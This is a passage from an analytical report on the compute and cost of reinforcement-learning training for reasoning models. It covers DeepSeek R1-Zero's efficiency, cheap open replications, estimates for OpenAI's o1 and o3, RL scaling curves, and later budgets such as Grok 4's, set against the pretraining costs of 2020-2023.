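Dividing the FLOP count by the GPU-hours DeepSeek disclosed gives the throughput of each chip. With rollouts of 8,000 tokens, each chip did about 35 trillion useful operations per second during R1-Zero's training, compared with about 343 trillion during V3's pretraining, so the RL stage was about a tenth as efficient. The table's utilisation figure of 3.5% is relative to the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion used earlier for the H100, which is closely related to the H800. Relative to Erdil's 8-bit peak, utilisation was 2.3%.

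Erdil's errors therefore partly cancelled. His FLOP estimate was about fifty times too high, but so was his utilisation estimate by about ten times, which left his GPU-hours only five times too high. His estimate of seven to eight days was nearly right, since R1-Zero took a little over eight, but it ran on 512 chips rather than the full cluster of 2,048. He was correct in his main conclusion, that the RL stage was much cheaper than pretraining. He was wrong that very low utilisation was unrealistic. DeepSeek could tolerate it because the run needed so few FLOP.

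DeepSeek's training loop helps explain the inefficiency. The model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, which the software split into 16 batches of 512 for 16 successive updates. The 10,400 steps therefore consisted of 650 cycles of generation and training, each lasting about 18 minutes on average. Spread over 512 chips, 8,192 rollouts come to 16 per chip, and fewer once the short ones have finished, so the chips did little work each time they fetched the weights from memory.

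Waiting for the longest rollout must have made things worse. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 tokens takes 22. If at least one of the 8,192 rollouts in every cycle ran to the limit, generation would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours. DeepSeek's speed in training may have been different, because it used a small extra module to guess several tokens ahead, which the main model could then check all at once. The supplement describes this as a way to finish the longest rollouts sooner, so DeepSeek saw them as a problem.

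Switching between phases also added some overhead. After the model generated its answers, the software moved it out of the chips' memory to make room for the reference model, and later loaded the trainable copy for the updates. DeepSeek avoided some of the delay, for example by checking answers while the chips were busy with other work.

The price check shows the same inefficiency. R1-Zero cost $202,000 for about 43 billion tokens, or $4.70 per million, more than four times DeepSeek's full price for customers. Learning accounts for some of the difference. But a commercial service can also keep its chips busy by starting new requests as old ones finish, while DeepSeek's loop had to wait for the whole group of rollouts to finish before starting more.

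### Which share to use

R1-Zero's RL stage was 0.4% of V3's pretraining by FLOP and 4% by GPU-hours, and the older estimate of 20% is still in circulation.

GPU-hours are the right measure of whether a lab could have afforded the run, because the lab pays for a chip whether it is calculating or waiting. The 4% figure also comes from two totals that DeepSeek disclosed for the same type of chip, so it doesn't depend on an assumption about rollout length.

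The FLOP share instead measures how much arithmetic the learning required, so it is the better starting point for estimating what the same training would take on another model. A dense model of 370 billion parameters would need about ten times as many FLOP as V3 to generate and learn from the same rollouts. The FLOP count also helps estimate the potential savings from better software. At the efficiency of pretraining, R1-Zero would have taken about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000. No lab should expect to reach that figure, since generation inherently uses the chips less efficiently, but the cost could have been well below $202,000.

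The 20% figure doesn't describe DeepSeek's actual run, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* later used it, with caveats, as a baseline for estimating how much compute went into OpenAI's o1. Estimates based on Erdil's FLOP count are also off by a factor of about fifty. Those based on his $1 million figure are closer, because the actual cost was about a third of that.

All of these percentages also depend on V3, which was cheap to train for a model of its quality. The number of RL steps a model needs has no fixed relation to the length of its pretraining, so the cost of reasoning RL at another lab can't be estimated as 4% of its pretraining budget.

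## Small replications and open models with known RL costs

Since January 2025, developers other than DeepSeek have published RL runs that cost from $5 to more than $500,000. Several of these runs started from a model that had already learned to reason by copying another one, so the low cost of the cheapest runs doesn't mean that almost anyone could have trained a reasoning model in 2021.

In a fresh run, RL starts from a base model straight from pretraining. In an inherited run, developers first fine-tune the base model on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, such as R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini. RL then improves a model that already writes long reasoning.

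A lab in 2021 couldn't have done an inherited run, because there was no reasoning model to copy. The price of such a run also leaves out the cost of training the model that wrote the solutions. So only fresh runs are evidence of what a lab could have done before o1. This evidence is imperfect, because most fresh runs used Qwen2.5, a family of models that Alibaba released in September 2024 after pretraining them on far more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

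### Fresh runs

The cheapest fresh run, reported in *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026), cost $4.71 at rental prices from November 2026. Chung and Du trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on maths, on about 8,600 maths problems. Training took a little over seven hours on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 79.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 10.8% to 23.9% on the harder AIME 2024.

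The run consisted of 500 updates with 128 rollouts each. If the rollouts averaged 700 tokens, the run took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the counting rule for RL. That is less than half the compute Zhang and colleagues used to pretrain their 100-million-parameter experimental model.

Chung and Du's main contribution is a way to save memory. Training software normally stores several extra numbers for every weight, including a high-precision copy and running averages of past updates. They compress the averages and replace the copy with a small record of the rounding error, which cuts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model from 113 to 18 gigabytes. No lab had this method in 2021, but the run would have been cheap without it, since ordinary training in the same software cost $46. Chung and Du also put the cost of six models that other groups trained from the same base at between $54 and $1,077.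 The six models' scores are similar.

The $4.71 may not have bought much reasoning. This model's answers shrank from about 1,100 tokens to about 600 during training, whereas R1-Zero's grew longer. Some of the gain on MATH-500 is also easy to get without training. The base model scores 30.2% when it picks its tokens partly at random and 50.0% when it always picks the most likely one, so about 20 points of the 50-point gain could come from the model becoming more consistent.

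In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on two GPUs for less than $30. The tasks were multiplication and Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check answers to both instantly. The model learned to search through possible combinations and check its own work. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did not, so the minimum size for Countdown seems to lie between the two.

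TinyZero is good evidence that RL can produce searching and self-checking in a plain base model, but it isn't evidence that $30 buys a general reasoning model. Countdown rewards the single strategy of trying a combination, checking the total and trying again, and Pan and colleagues did not show that this skill carries over to other kinds of problem.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came much closer to repeating R1-Zero in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They assembled about 129,000 maths and reasoning problems and applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes, rewarding only correct final answers.

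| Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.0% | 31.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 58.0% |
| 7 billion | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| 32 billion | 48.1% | 92.2% |

DeepSeek had trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by RL alone and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many steps. But each of their steps used 64 rollouts for each of 128 problems, so their 1,200 steps produced 9.8 million rollouts. If DeepSeek used 512 rollouts per step, as it did for R1-Zero, ten times as many steps would have produced only 6.1 million. Taking fewer steps therefore probably didn't save compute.

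Hu and colleagues don't give GPU-hours, but their settings allow a rough estimate. They used PPO with a separate value model as large as the main one, so the factor of 8 in the counting rule becomes at least 14. Assuming an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout:

9.8 million × 4,000 × 32 billion × 14 ≈ 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

That is in the same range as R1-Zero. At 10% utilisation it would take about 50,000 H100-hours, or $100,000 at $2 an hour. The project's software, *Open Reasoner Zero*, comes with instructions for starting this training on 16 machines. If each had the usual eight GPUs, the run would have lasted about 16 days, which is plausible. Both the rollout length and the utilisation are guesses, so the true cost could easily be half or double this.

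*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest fresh run, applied RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active. After the first RL stage, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. A smaller model from the same family, with 7.4 billion active parameters, scored 71.2%. The team used 320 H200s, a newer chip than the H100. At $2 per GPU-hour, a cluster of that size costs a little over $100,000 a week.

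Ring-Zero is weaker evidence about 2021 than the Qwen2.5 runs are, despite its much better score. Its base model is newer than R1, and by then the web contained a lot of text written by reasoning models. A base model can learn their reasoning patterns from such text even without fine-tuning. This is much less of a concern for Qwen2.5, because it came out before R1 and OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden.

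### Inherited runs

Tina, a group of small models by Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026), is the best-known inexpensive example of a run that built on a model already trained on reasoning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. They then trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, on two rented GPUs at about $1 an hour each. Their best version cost $9, with $8 for training and $1 for testing. All the experiments in the paper cost $798 in total.

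That version scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, solving 13 of the 30 problems with one attempt at each. On a test this small, chance can easily move the score nine points in either direction. Wang and colleagues suspect that RL with LoRA works so cheaply because it mainly adapts the model to the reasoning format that earns rewards and leaves its knowledge unchanged. If they are right, the model already had most of the ability before the $9 training run.

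In a similar case from 2026, Chung and Du spent $23.53 to train Qwen3.8-27B for 100 steps, raising its AIME 2024 score from 25.8% to 51.1%. But they gave it problems in its own chat format, which suggests that Alibaba had already trained the model well beyond pretraining, so this probably shouldn't count as a fresh run.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, had an unusually short RL stage of 90 steps. Each step used 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens off a graph and calculated the total as follows:

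90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

460 million × 14 billion × 6 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The factor of 6 doesn't count the compute for generating the rollouts. With the usual factor of 8, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute. At 5% utilisation, that would take about 300 H100-hours and cost about $600. Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on o3-mini's output before RL, so it is hard to say how much of its reasoning ability came from RL.

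A model for Indian languages had a similarly small RL stage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 763 H200-hours for the 40 RL steps that led to the released version, compared with about 17,205 for fine-tuning. These figures exclude tests, retries and discarded runs. At $2 an hour, the RL would have cost about $1,500, although H200s often rent for more.

DeepScaleR cost about $4,500, or 3,800 A100-hours. Luo, Tan and colleagues started from the same R1-trained model as Tina and trained it on about 40,000 maths problems. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, slightly above the 40.0% of o1-preview, OpenAI's first release of o1. The team saved computing by limiting answers to a short length at first, then raising the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000 tokens.

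Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating R1's training schedule, even on a model this small, would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours. Their own run took about one-eighteenth of that. They credit both the gradual lengthening and the head start from R1, but their figures don't separate the two effects. At the price they paid, 70,000 hours would have cost about $83,000, which a large lab could still afford but is much more than the prices that made small replications famous.

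Nvidia made Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a much larger model, by cutting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B down to 253 billion parameters, pretraining it further, and fine-tuning it on data that included R1's reasoning. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that RL then took about 140,000 H100-hours, which would cost $280,000 at $2 an hour, close to the full bill for R1. With 576 chips, it would have taken about ten days. RL raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 66.4% to 76.0%. Nvidia found that fine-tuning alone could bring the model close to R1 but not past it, and considers large-scale RL essential for surpassing the model that supplied the examples.

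Epoch AI converts the 140,000 GPU-hours into about 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, which is probably too high. R1-Zero seems to have run at about 3.5%, and at that rate Nvidia's RL stage would have used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The lower estimate doesn't change the GPU-hours or the price.

The most expensive of these runs produced MiniMax-M1. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax says that RL took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in rent. That works out to about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 an hour. The training problems covered maths, programming, 41 kinds of logic puzzle and real software repairs, along with some tasks, such as creative writing, that a learned reward model judged. On MiniMax's tests, the model was comparable to or better than other strong open models, including the original R1.

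Before RL, MiniMax continued pretraining the model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and text related to reasoning. With 45.9 billion active parameters, that takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek reached when pretraining V3, it would have cost around $3.3 million, about six times as much as the RL stage. MiniMax then fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning, so RL didn't start from a base model. MiniMax didn't say who or what wrote the examples, so it is unclear whether M1 learned its reasoning from another model.

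| Run | Where RL started | RL computing | Cost of RL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh** | | | | |
| PocketRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 RTX 5090-hours | $4.71 | AIME 2024: 23.9% |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | 2 GPUs | under $30 | search and self-checking on Countdown |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 50,000 H100-hours (rough estimate) | $100,000 (rough estimate) | AIME 2024: 48.1% |
| Ring-Zero, first RL stage | base model with 1 trillion parameters | 320 H200s, time unknown | unknown | AIME 2024: 89.1% |
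| **Inherited** | | | | |
| Tina | 1.5B model trained on R1's output | about 8 L40S-hours | $9 with testing | AIME 2024: 43.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14B model trained on o3-mini's output | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (estimate) | $600 (rough estimate) | strong for its size |
| DeepScaleR | same model as Tina | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | AIME 2024: 43.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 253B model trained on R1's output | 140,000 H100-hours | $280,000 at $2 an hour | GPQA Diamond: 76.0% |
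| **Fine-tuned first, origin of reasoning unclear** | | | | |
| Indian-language model | fine-tuned model | 763 H200-hours | $1,500 at $2 an hour | released after 40 steps |
| MiniMax-M1 | model fine-tuned on long reasoning | 258,000 H800-hours | $534,700 | comparable to R1 |

### How much the inherited reasoning was worth

Tina and DeepScaleR both started from a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on R1's solutions. Chung and Du measured 2.5% on AIME 2024 for the base model. The score was 28.8% after DeepSeek's fine-tuning and 43.1% after DeepScaleR's RL, so the fine-tuning added about 26 points and RL added another 14.

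Fresh RL on the same base model did much worse. Chung and Du's own version reached 10.8% for $5.31. The best one they tested was another group's Oat-Zero, which reached 19.2% for an estimated $99. Chung and Du limited answers to 3,000 tokens, which can hurt a model that reasons at length, but the limit probably made little difference to models whose answers averaged around 1,000 tokens or fewer.

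The gap is even wider for somewhat larger models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Nvidia fine-tuned on reasoning examples scored 62.5% on AIME 2024 before any RL. The 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error, scored 17.9%. In early experiments, Nvidia likewise found that small models gain less from RL than from copying a stronger model, so it applied reasoning RL only to its largest model.

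This makes the cheap inherited runs a poor guide to 2021. A lab with a small model and $9 would have started near 2.5%, because it had no R1 to raise the score to 28.8%. To make a fresh model good at AIME problems, Hu and colleagues had to use one with 32 billion parameters and probably spend about $100,000. That is thousands of times the price of Tina, but still small compared with the cost of pretraining a large model.

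### What went wrong along the way

The larger projects also show how easily this kind of training can fail. Like DeepSeek, Hu and colleagues found that PPO worked well with λ at 1.0 but not at 0.95, where the reward rose slowly and answer lengths became unstable, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one company's software.

When MiniMax first tried RL on a base model without fine-tuning, GRPO failed to produce long reasoning. The company traced this to a rule, shared with PPO, that is meant to keep the model from changing too fast. Both methods can use one batch of rollouts for several updates, 16 in MiniMax's case, and they ignore a token once its probability has changed by too large a proportion since the model wrote the rollout.

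Words such as "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark where a model goes back to correct a mistake. The base model rarely wrote them, so even a tiny increase in their probability was a large proportional change. The rule therefore tended to discard these words after the first update, which kept them from contributing to later ones. MiniMax's replacement keeps every token and limits how much each one counts. In a test on Qwen2.5-32B, it matched DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, in half as many training steps.

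Rounding errors also disrupted training. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and train with another, and because the two round differently, they calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. MiniMax found that this mismatch stopped the reward from growing. In tests on their smaller model, Tang and colleagues found that training collapsed within about 800 steps unless they corrected for the mismatch.

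Findings differ on some of the other settings. Tang and colleagues' training crashed when they removed the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, while Hu and colleagues got their best results without any such penalty. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues updated the model only once per batch of rollouts, so it never learned from outdated answers, whereas Tang and colleagues updated it several times.

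These failures fit the missing-recipe explanation. But Hu and colleagues succeeded with standard PPO, an algorithm from 2017, and a reward of 1 or 0. The recipe can be very simple with a base model as good as Qwen2.5-32B, and a lab could have found the right λ by testing a few values on a small model, at a cost of perhaps a few hundred dollars each. If the base models of the time were already good enough, the missing recipe alone does not easily explain the delay.

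## OpenAI's o-series and the growth of RL budgets since

OpenAI had no reasoning model to copy when it made o1, so the amount it spent on the RL stage would be the best evidence of what a first success cost. The company has never published that figure. Outsiders can use two charts it has published to compare o1 with its successor, o3, but not to work out what either cost.

### Two charts without amounts

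*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, included the first chart. It plots o1's score on AIME, with one attempt per problem, against the compute spent on RL. The score climbs fairly steadily along a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. The finished o1 scored 74.4%, o1-preview 44.6% and GPT-4o 9.3%. OpenAI calls the training "highly data-efficient" but doesn't say how many problems or GPU-hours it took.

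The second chart comes from the livestream that launched o3 in April 2025, only four months after o1's release. It shows both models on one axis, with the finished o3 at ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI's written announcement (2025) also describes "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute, and VentureBeat reports that two OpenAI researchers said the same at a press conference.

"Training compute" on the chart's axis could mean all of training or only the RL stage. Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly means the RL stage. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. If the axis included pretraining, that version would have had almost no pretraining, yet it would have beaten GPT-4o on a test where even the best models did poorly until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to train many copies of o1 and abandon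 most of them early in pretraining just to plot the chart.

If Epoch AI is right, the left end of the chart is the most useful part for dating the method. A ten-thousandth of o3's RL compute is a thousandth of o1's, and it was enough for a score of 25%. If each tenfold increase in compute then raised the score by the same amount until it reached o1's 74%, each would have added about 16 points. The last of the three increases would have used nine tenths of all the compute for the same gain as the first. This estimate is rough because OpenAI doesn't say which base model o1 started from or how long each version could think during the test.

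### How much o1 and o3 might have used

To estimate the absolute amounts, Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1, which has similar scores to o1, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra as stand-ins for o1. It put the RL stage of each at more than 10²³ FLOP and thought that o1, and especially o3, could have used more.

For the upper end of its estimate, Epoch AI relied on Amodei's remark that RL budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars were still to come. At the price DeepSeek paid for V3's pretraining, that much money buys about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest complete training runs at the time. Epoch AI concluded that o1, and most likely o3, were below that level, but probably not by many orders of magnitude.

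The lower figure has not held up, because both runs probably took only 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP. The range for o1 therefore runs from about 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither end is a strict limit.

There is some reason to think o1's RL training cost more than R1's. o1 was much more expensive to use, which suggests a larger model, and a larger model makes every rollout more expensive. It is harder to guess which company trained more efficiently. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning since 2023 and had more experience, while DeepSeek had fewer chips and a stronger incentive to economise.

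If o1 took the same 101,000 GPU-hours as R1-Zero, o3 would have taken about a million, which would cost $2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If o1 took ten times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, the bill would have been $2 million for o1 and $20 million for o3.

### What o1's gain was worth

The benefit is easier to estimate than the cost, because anyone can test the finished models. Epoch AI's central estimate, from its fitted curve, is that the benefit was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a measure it calls the compute-equivalent gain.

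On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o is about 9. On other tests and for other pairs of models, the gain ranges from 1 to 100. One such pair is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI treats as the same model before and after reasoning training.

That pair is useful because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI found that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally. Since the two factors multiply, each would account for a factor of about 3 in a tenfold gain. A lab therefore pays for only part of the gain during training. The rest comes from extended thinking, which made the model's answers 10 to 20 times as long, a cost that recurs with every question.

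These estimates are loose because they depend on few data points and on guesses about which non-reasoning model each reasoning model should be compared with. The fitted curve also ignores other improvements in pretraining, and Epoch AI thinks this omission could make the gain from reasoning look too small. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

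Even so, reasoning RL cost little for what it gained. Epoch AI believes these early reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. At V3's prices, raising pretraining compute tenfold would have cost another $48 million, while R1-Zero's RL cost $202,000. Epoch AI could not calculate a gain for DeepSeek's models, so this comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

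### How scores rise with RL compute

In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues published a study, done mostly at Meta, that measured the return on RL compute in actual GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a collection of about 53,000 maths problems and held back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average share of correct answers, or pass rate. They found that the results followed an S-shaped curve:

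R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after spending compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute, so A − R₀ is the largest gain available. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe can therefore be better because it raises the ceiling or because it approaches the same ceiling with less compute.

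Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL, for which they fitted a B of about 2 in one set of comparisons. With B at exactly 2, the formula gives:

| Share of the possible gain | Compute, as a multiple of C_mid |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 99% | 10 |

If C_mid costs $100,000, that amount buys the first 50% of the gain. A second $100,000 buys the next 30%, and a third buys another 10%. The next 9% costs about $700,000.

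To test whether the curve could predict a long run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and extended it to 100,000. The model's actual pass rate stayed close to the forecast. The method also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000. These runs used Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip than DeepSeek's H800, so the 100,000-hour run probably had far more computing power available than R1-Zero did in about the same number of hours.

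Some of the results also bear on why reasoning training came late. In one test, the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which reduces the mismatch between the generating and training programs that had troubled MiniMax. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, much more than chance would explain, since three repeats of the same ScaleRL run differed by only about 0.02. According to the fitted curves, a lab without this fix could not have closed the gap by spending more.

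A lab that chose its methods from short, cheap experiments could also easily have picked the wrong ones. Small batches did better than large ones early in training but then fell behind. Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the model's early progress but raised the level of performance it could eventually reach.

It might even have concluded that RL didn't work, since the formula gives only 1% of the gain at a tenth of C_mid. But that part of the curve is unreliable because Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most of their fits. Including very early results had made the fits less stable.

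The base model also mattered a great deal. Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. Spending more on RL is therefore a poor substitute for a good base model, at least with this recipe.

Several papers from 2026 use a simpler curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, point out that most RL runs stop long before the plateau appears. Up to that point, a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits about as well:

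R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × log(C ÷ C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is now the score at that amount, and B_lin determines how many points the score gains each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 200 steps and fitted both curves to the results almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total compute, to see which curve better predicted the later scores.

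A model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, but one trained on maths and code began to level off, so the line overestimated its scores. Both curves predicted maths scores fairly well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Doubling the compute is also a modest test when labs plan increases of ten times or more.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same straight-line growth in a commercial model, both in the success rate on single attempts and in the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Meta plots RL steps but gives no GPU-hours, so the cost can't be calculated from its chart.

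The line can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. But while it holds, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying total spending by the same factor. If that factor is ten, a lab that has spent $100,000 must spend another $900,000 for the next gain and $9 million more for the one after that. This is why RL budgets could start small and grow quickly.

### Budgets after o3

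Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to be brief. If RL compute kept rising tenfold every few months, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A shortage of suitable problems could slow it sooner.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it had reached this scale in July 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with over ten times as much compute as before. It also made the training six times as compute-efficient and collected checkable problems from many fields besides maths and code.

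xAI gave different versions of the tenfold claim. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the comparison was with Grok 3, xAI's previous model. At the launch, co-founder Jimmy Ba said Grok 4 had ten times the RL compute of any rival, according to R&D World. The comparison with Grok 3 is more credible, because xAI could hardly have known what its competitors spent.

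Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of that went to RL, the RL stage cost about $245 million and took 123 million GPU-hours, some 1,200 times as many as R1-Zero. The equal split is an assumption based on xAI's phrase "pretraining scale", and Epoch AI warns that its totals rest on vague public statements.

Another reason for caution is that the estimates for Grok 4 may be inconsistent. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing this by the GPU-hours implies that the GPUs averaged 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is hard to believe for a run with so much RL. Either xAI did much of the work in a lower-precision format, where the peak is higher, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

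"Pretraining scale" probably refers to GPU-hours rather than FLOP. In a separate study of training costs, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. At the midpoints, an RL stage that takes as many GPU-hours as pretraining does half as many FLOP.

DeepSeek's budgets have grown more slowly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's post-training (all training after pretraining and the extension to longer texts) took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining. Training R1 took 5.5% as much compute as pretraining V3. A year after V3, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) presented a model that DeepSeek says performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. According to an outside reader's summary, *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), that model's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining.

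If that percentage refers to V3's original pretraining, it comes to at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000, though this may include some training other than RL. DeepSeek had also introduced a form of attention that needs much less computing for long texts, so each dollar could buy more reasoning than it did for R1.

The RL compute for DeepSeek's next model, V4, is harder to estimate because it is spread over several models. DeepSeek trained separate experts for different subjects, each with fine-tuning and RL, and then trained a single model to reproduce their skills. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. That pretraining took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times V3's total, so even if RL's share stayed at 10%, its budget would be much larger.

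The highest shares come from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that for the February release, Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on an unchanged base model, so that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* describes a launch graphic that attributes about 85% of the total compute to Cursor's own training. If the other 15% was Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot.

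Not all of the 85% was RL, since Cursor also describes continued pretraining. But these figures are far above R1-Zero's 4%. A company that builds on someone else's moderately priced model can reach a high RL share with a budget far below xAI's.

Other announcements from 2026 have been less specific. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August, it said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks", but the passage quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) gives no amount.

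### The price of entry

By 2025, an RL stage could cost anything from about $100,000 to hundreds of millions of dollars:

| Model | RL compute in GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32 billion parameters | 50,000 (rough estimate) | $100,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | at least 266,000, if measured against V3's pretraining | at least $530,000 |
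| Grok 4 | 123 million, if half of all training | $246 million |

The Grok 4 figure is what xAI spent to compete with the best models of its day, so it has little bearing on whether reasoning training could have started earlier. A lab in 2021 would have had no reasoning models to compete with, and would have needed only a result good enough to persuade its managers to pay for a second, larger run. The top two rows are a much better guide to what that result would have cost.

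Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023. R1-Zero's RL stage would have occupied all of them for about an hour, while half of Grok 4's training would have taken 50 days. By 2025, OpenAI's capacity had grown to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough to do the Grok 4 work in three days. So in 2023 OpenAI had ample computing capacity for an RL stage like R1-Zero's, but it probably couldn't have run one like Grok 4's without stopping nearly everything else.

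The first success with reasoning RL may still have cost more than R1-Zero, since DeepSeek could follow o1 and start from a better base model. A weaker model might never have reached R1-Zero's score, however much was spent on training it.

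## Training budgets of 2020 to 2023 beside the cost of the RL stage

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's RL stage took 101,000 H800-hours, and the recalculation from its published settings gives about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Comparing this with what labs were already spending on pretraining shows whether they could have afforded it before o1. OpenAI, Google and Meta published enough about GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2 to establish that spending, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's figures, so outsiders have had to estimate them.

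### What labs spent on pretraining

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list the compute for every version of GPT-3. The largest has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

They also give this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The count leaves out attention, which they put at less than 10% of the total. Fortune (2024) cites a price estimate of more than $4.6 million from Lambda, a company that rents out chips.

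Google's 2022 model PaLM took about eight times as much compute. It has 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the total at 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lennart Heim, who writes about AI compute, quotes Google as saying that the training used 6,144 TPU v4 chips (Google's own AI chips) for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for another 336. That makes 8.4 million chip-hours, including some downtime and repeated steps.

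Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta's 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 A100-hours to train, and that all four sizes together took 3,311,616. Each size trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the counting rule gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest and about 1.5 × 10²⁴ for the family. The largest model therefore ran at about 43% of the A100's peak, a good rate for a run of that size.

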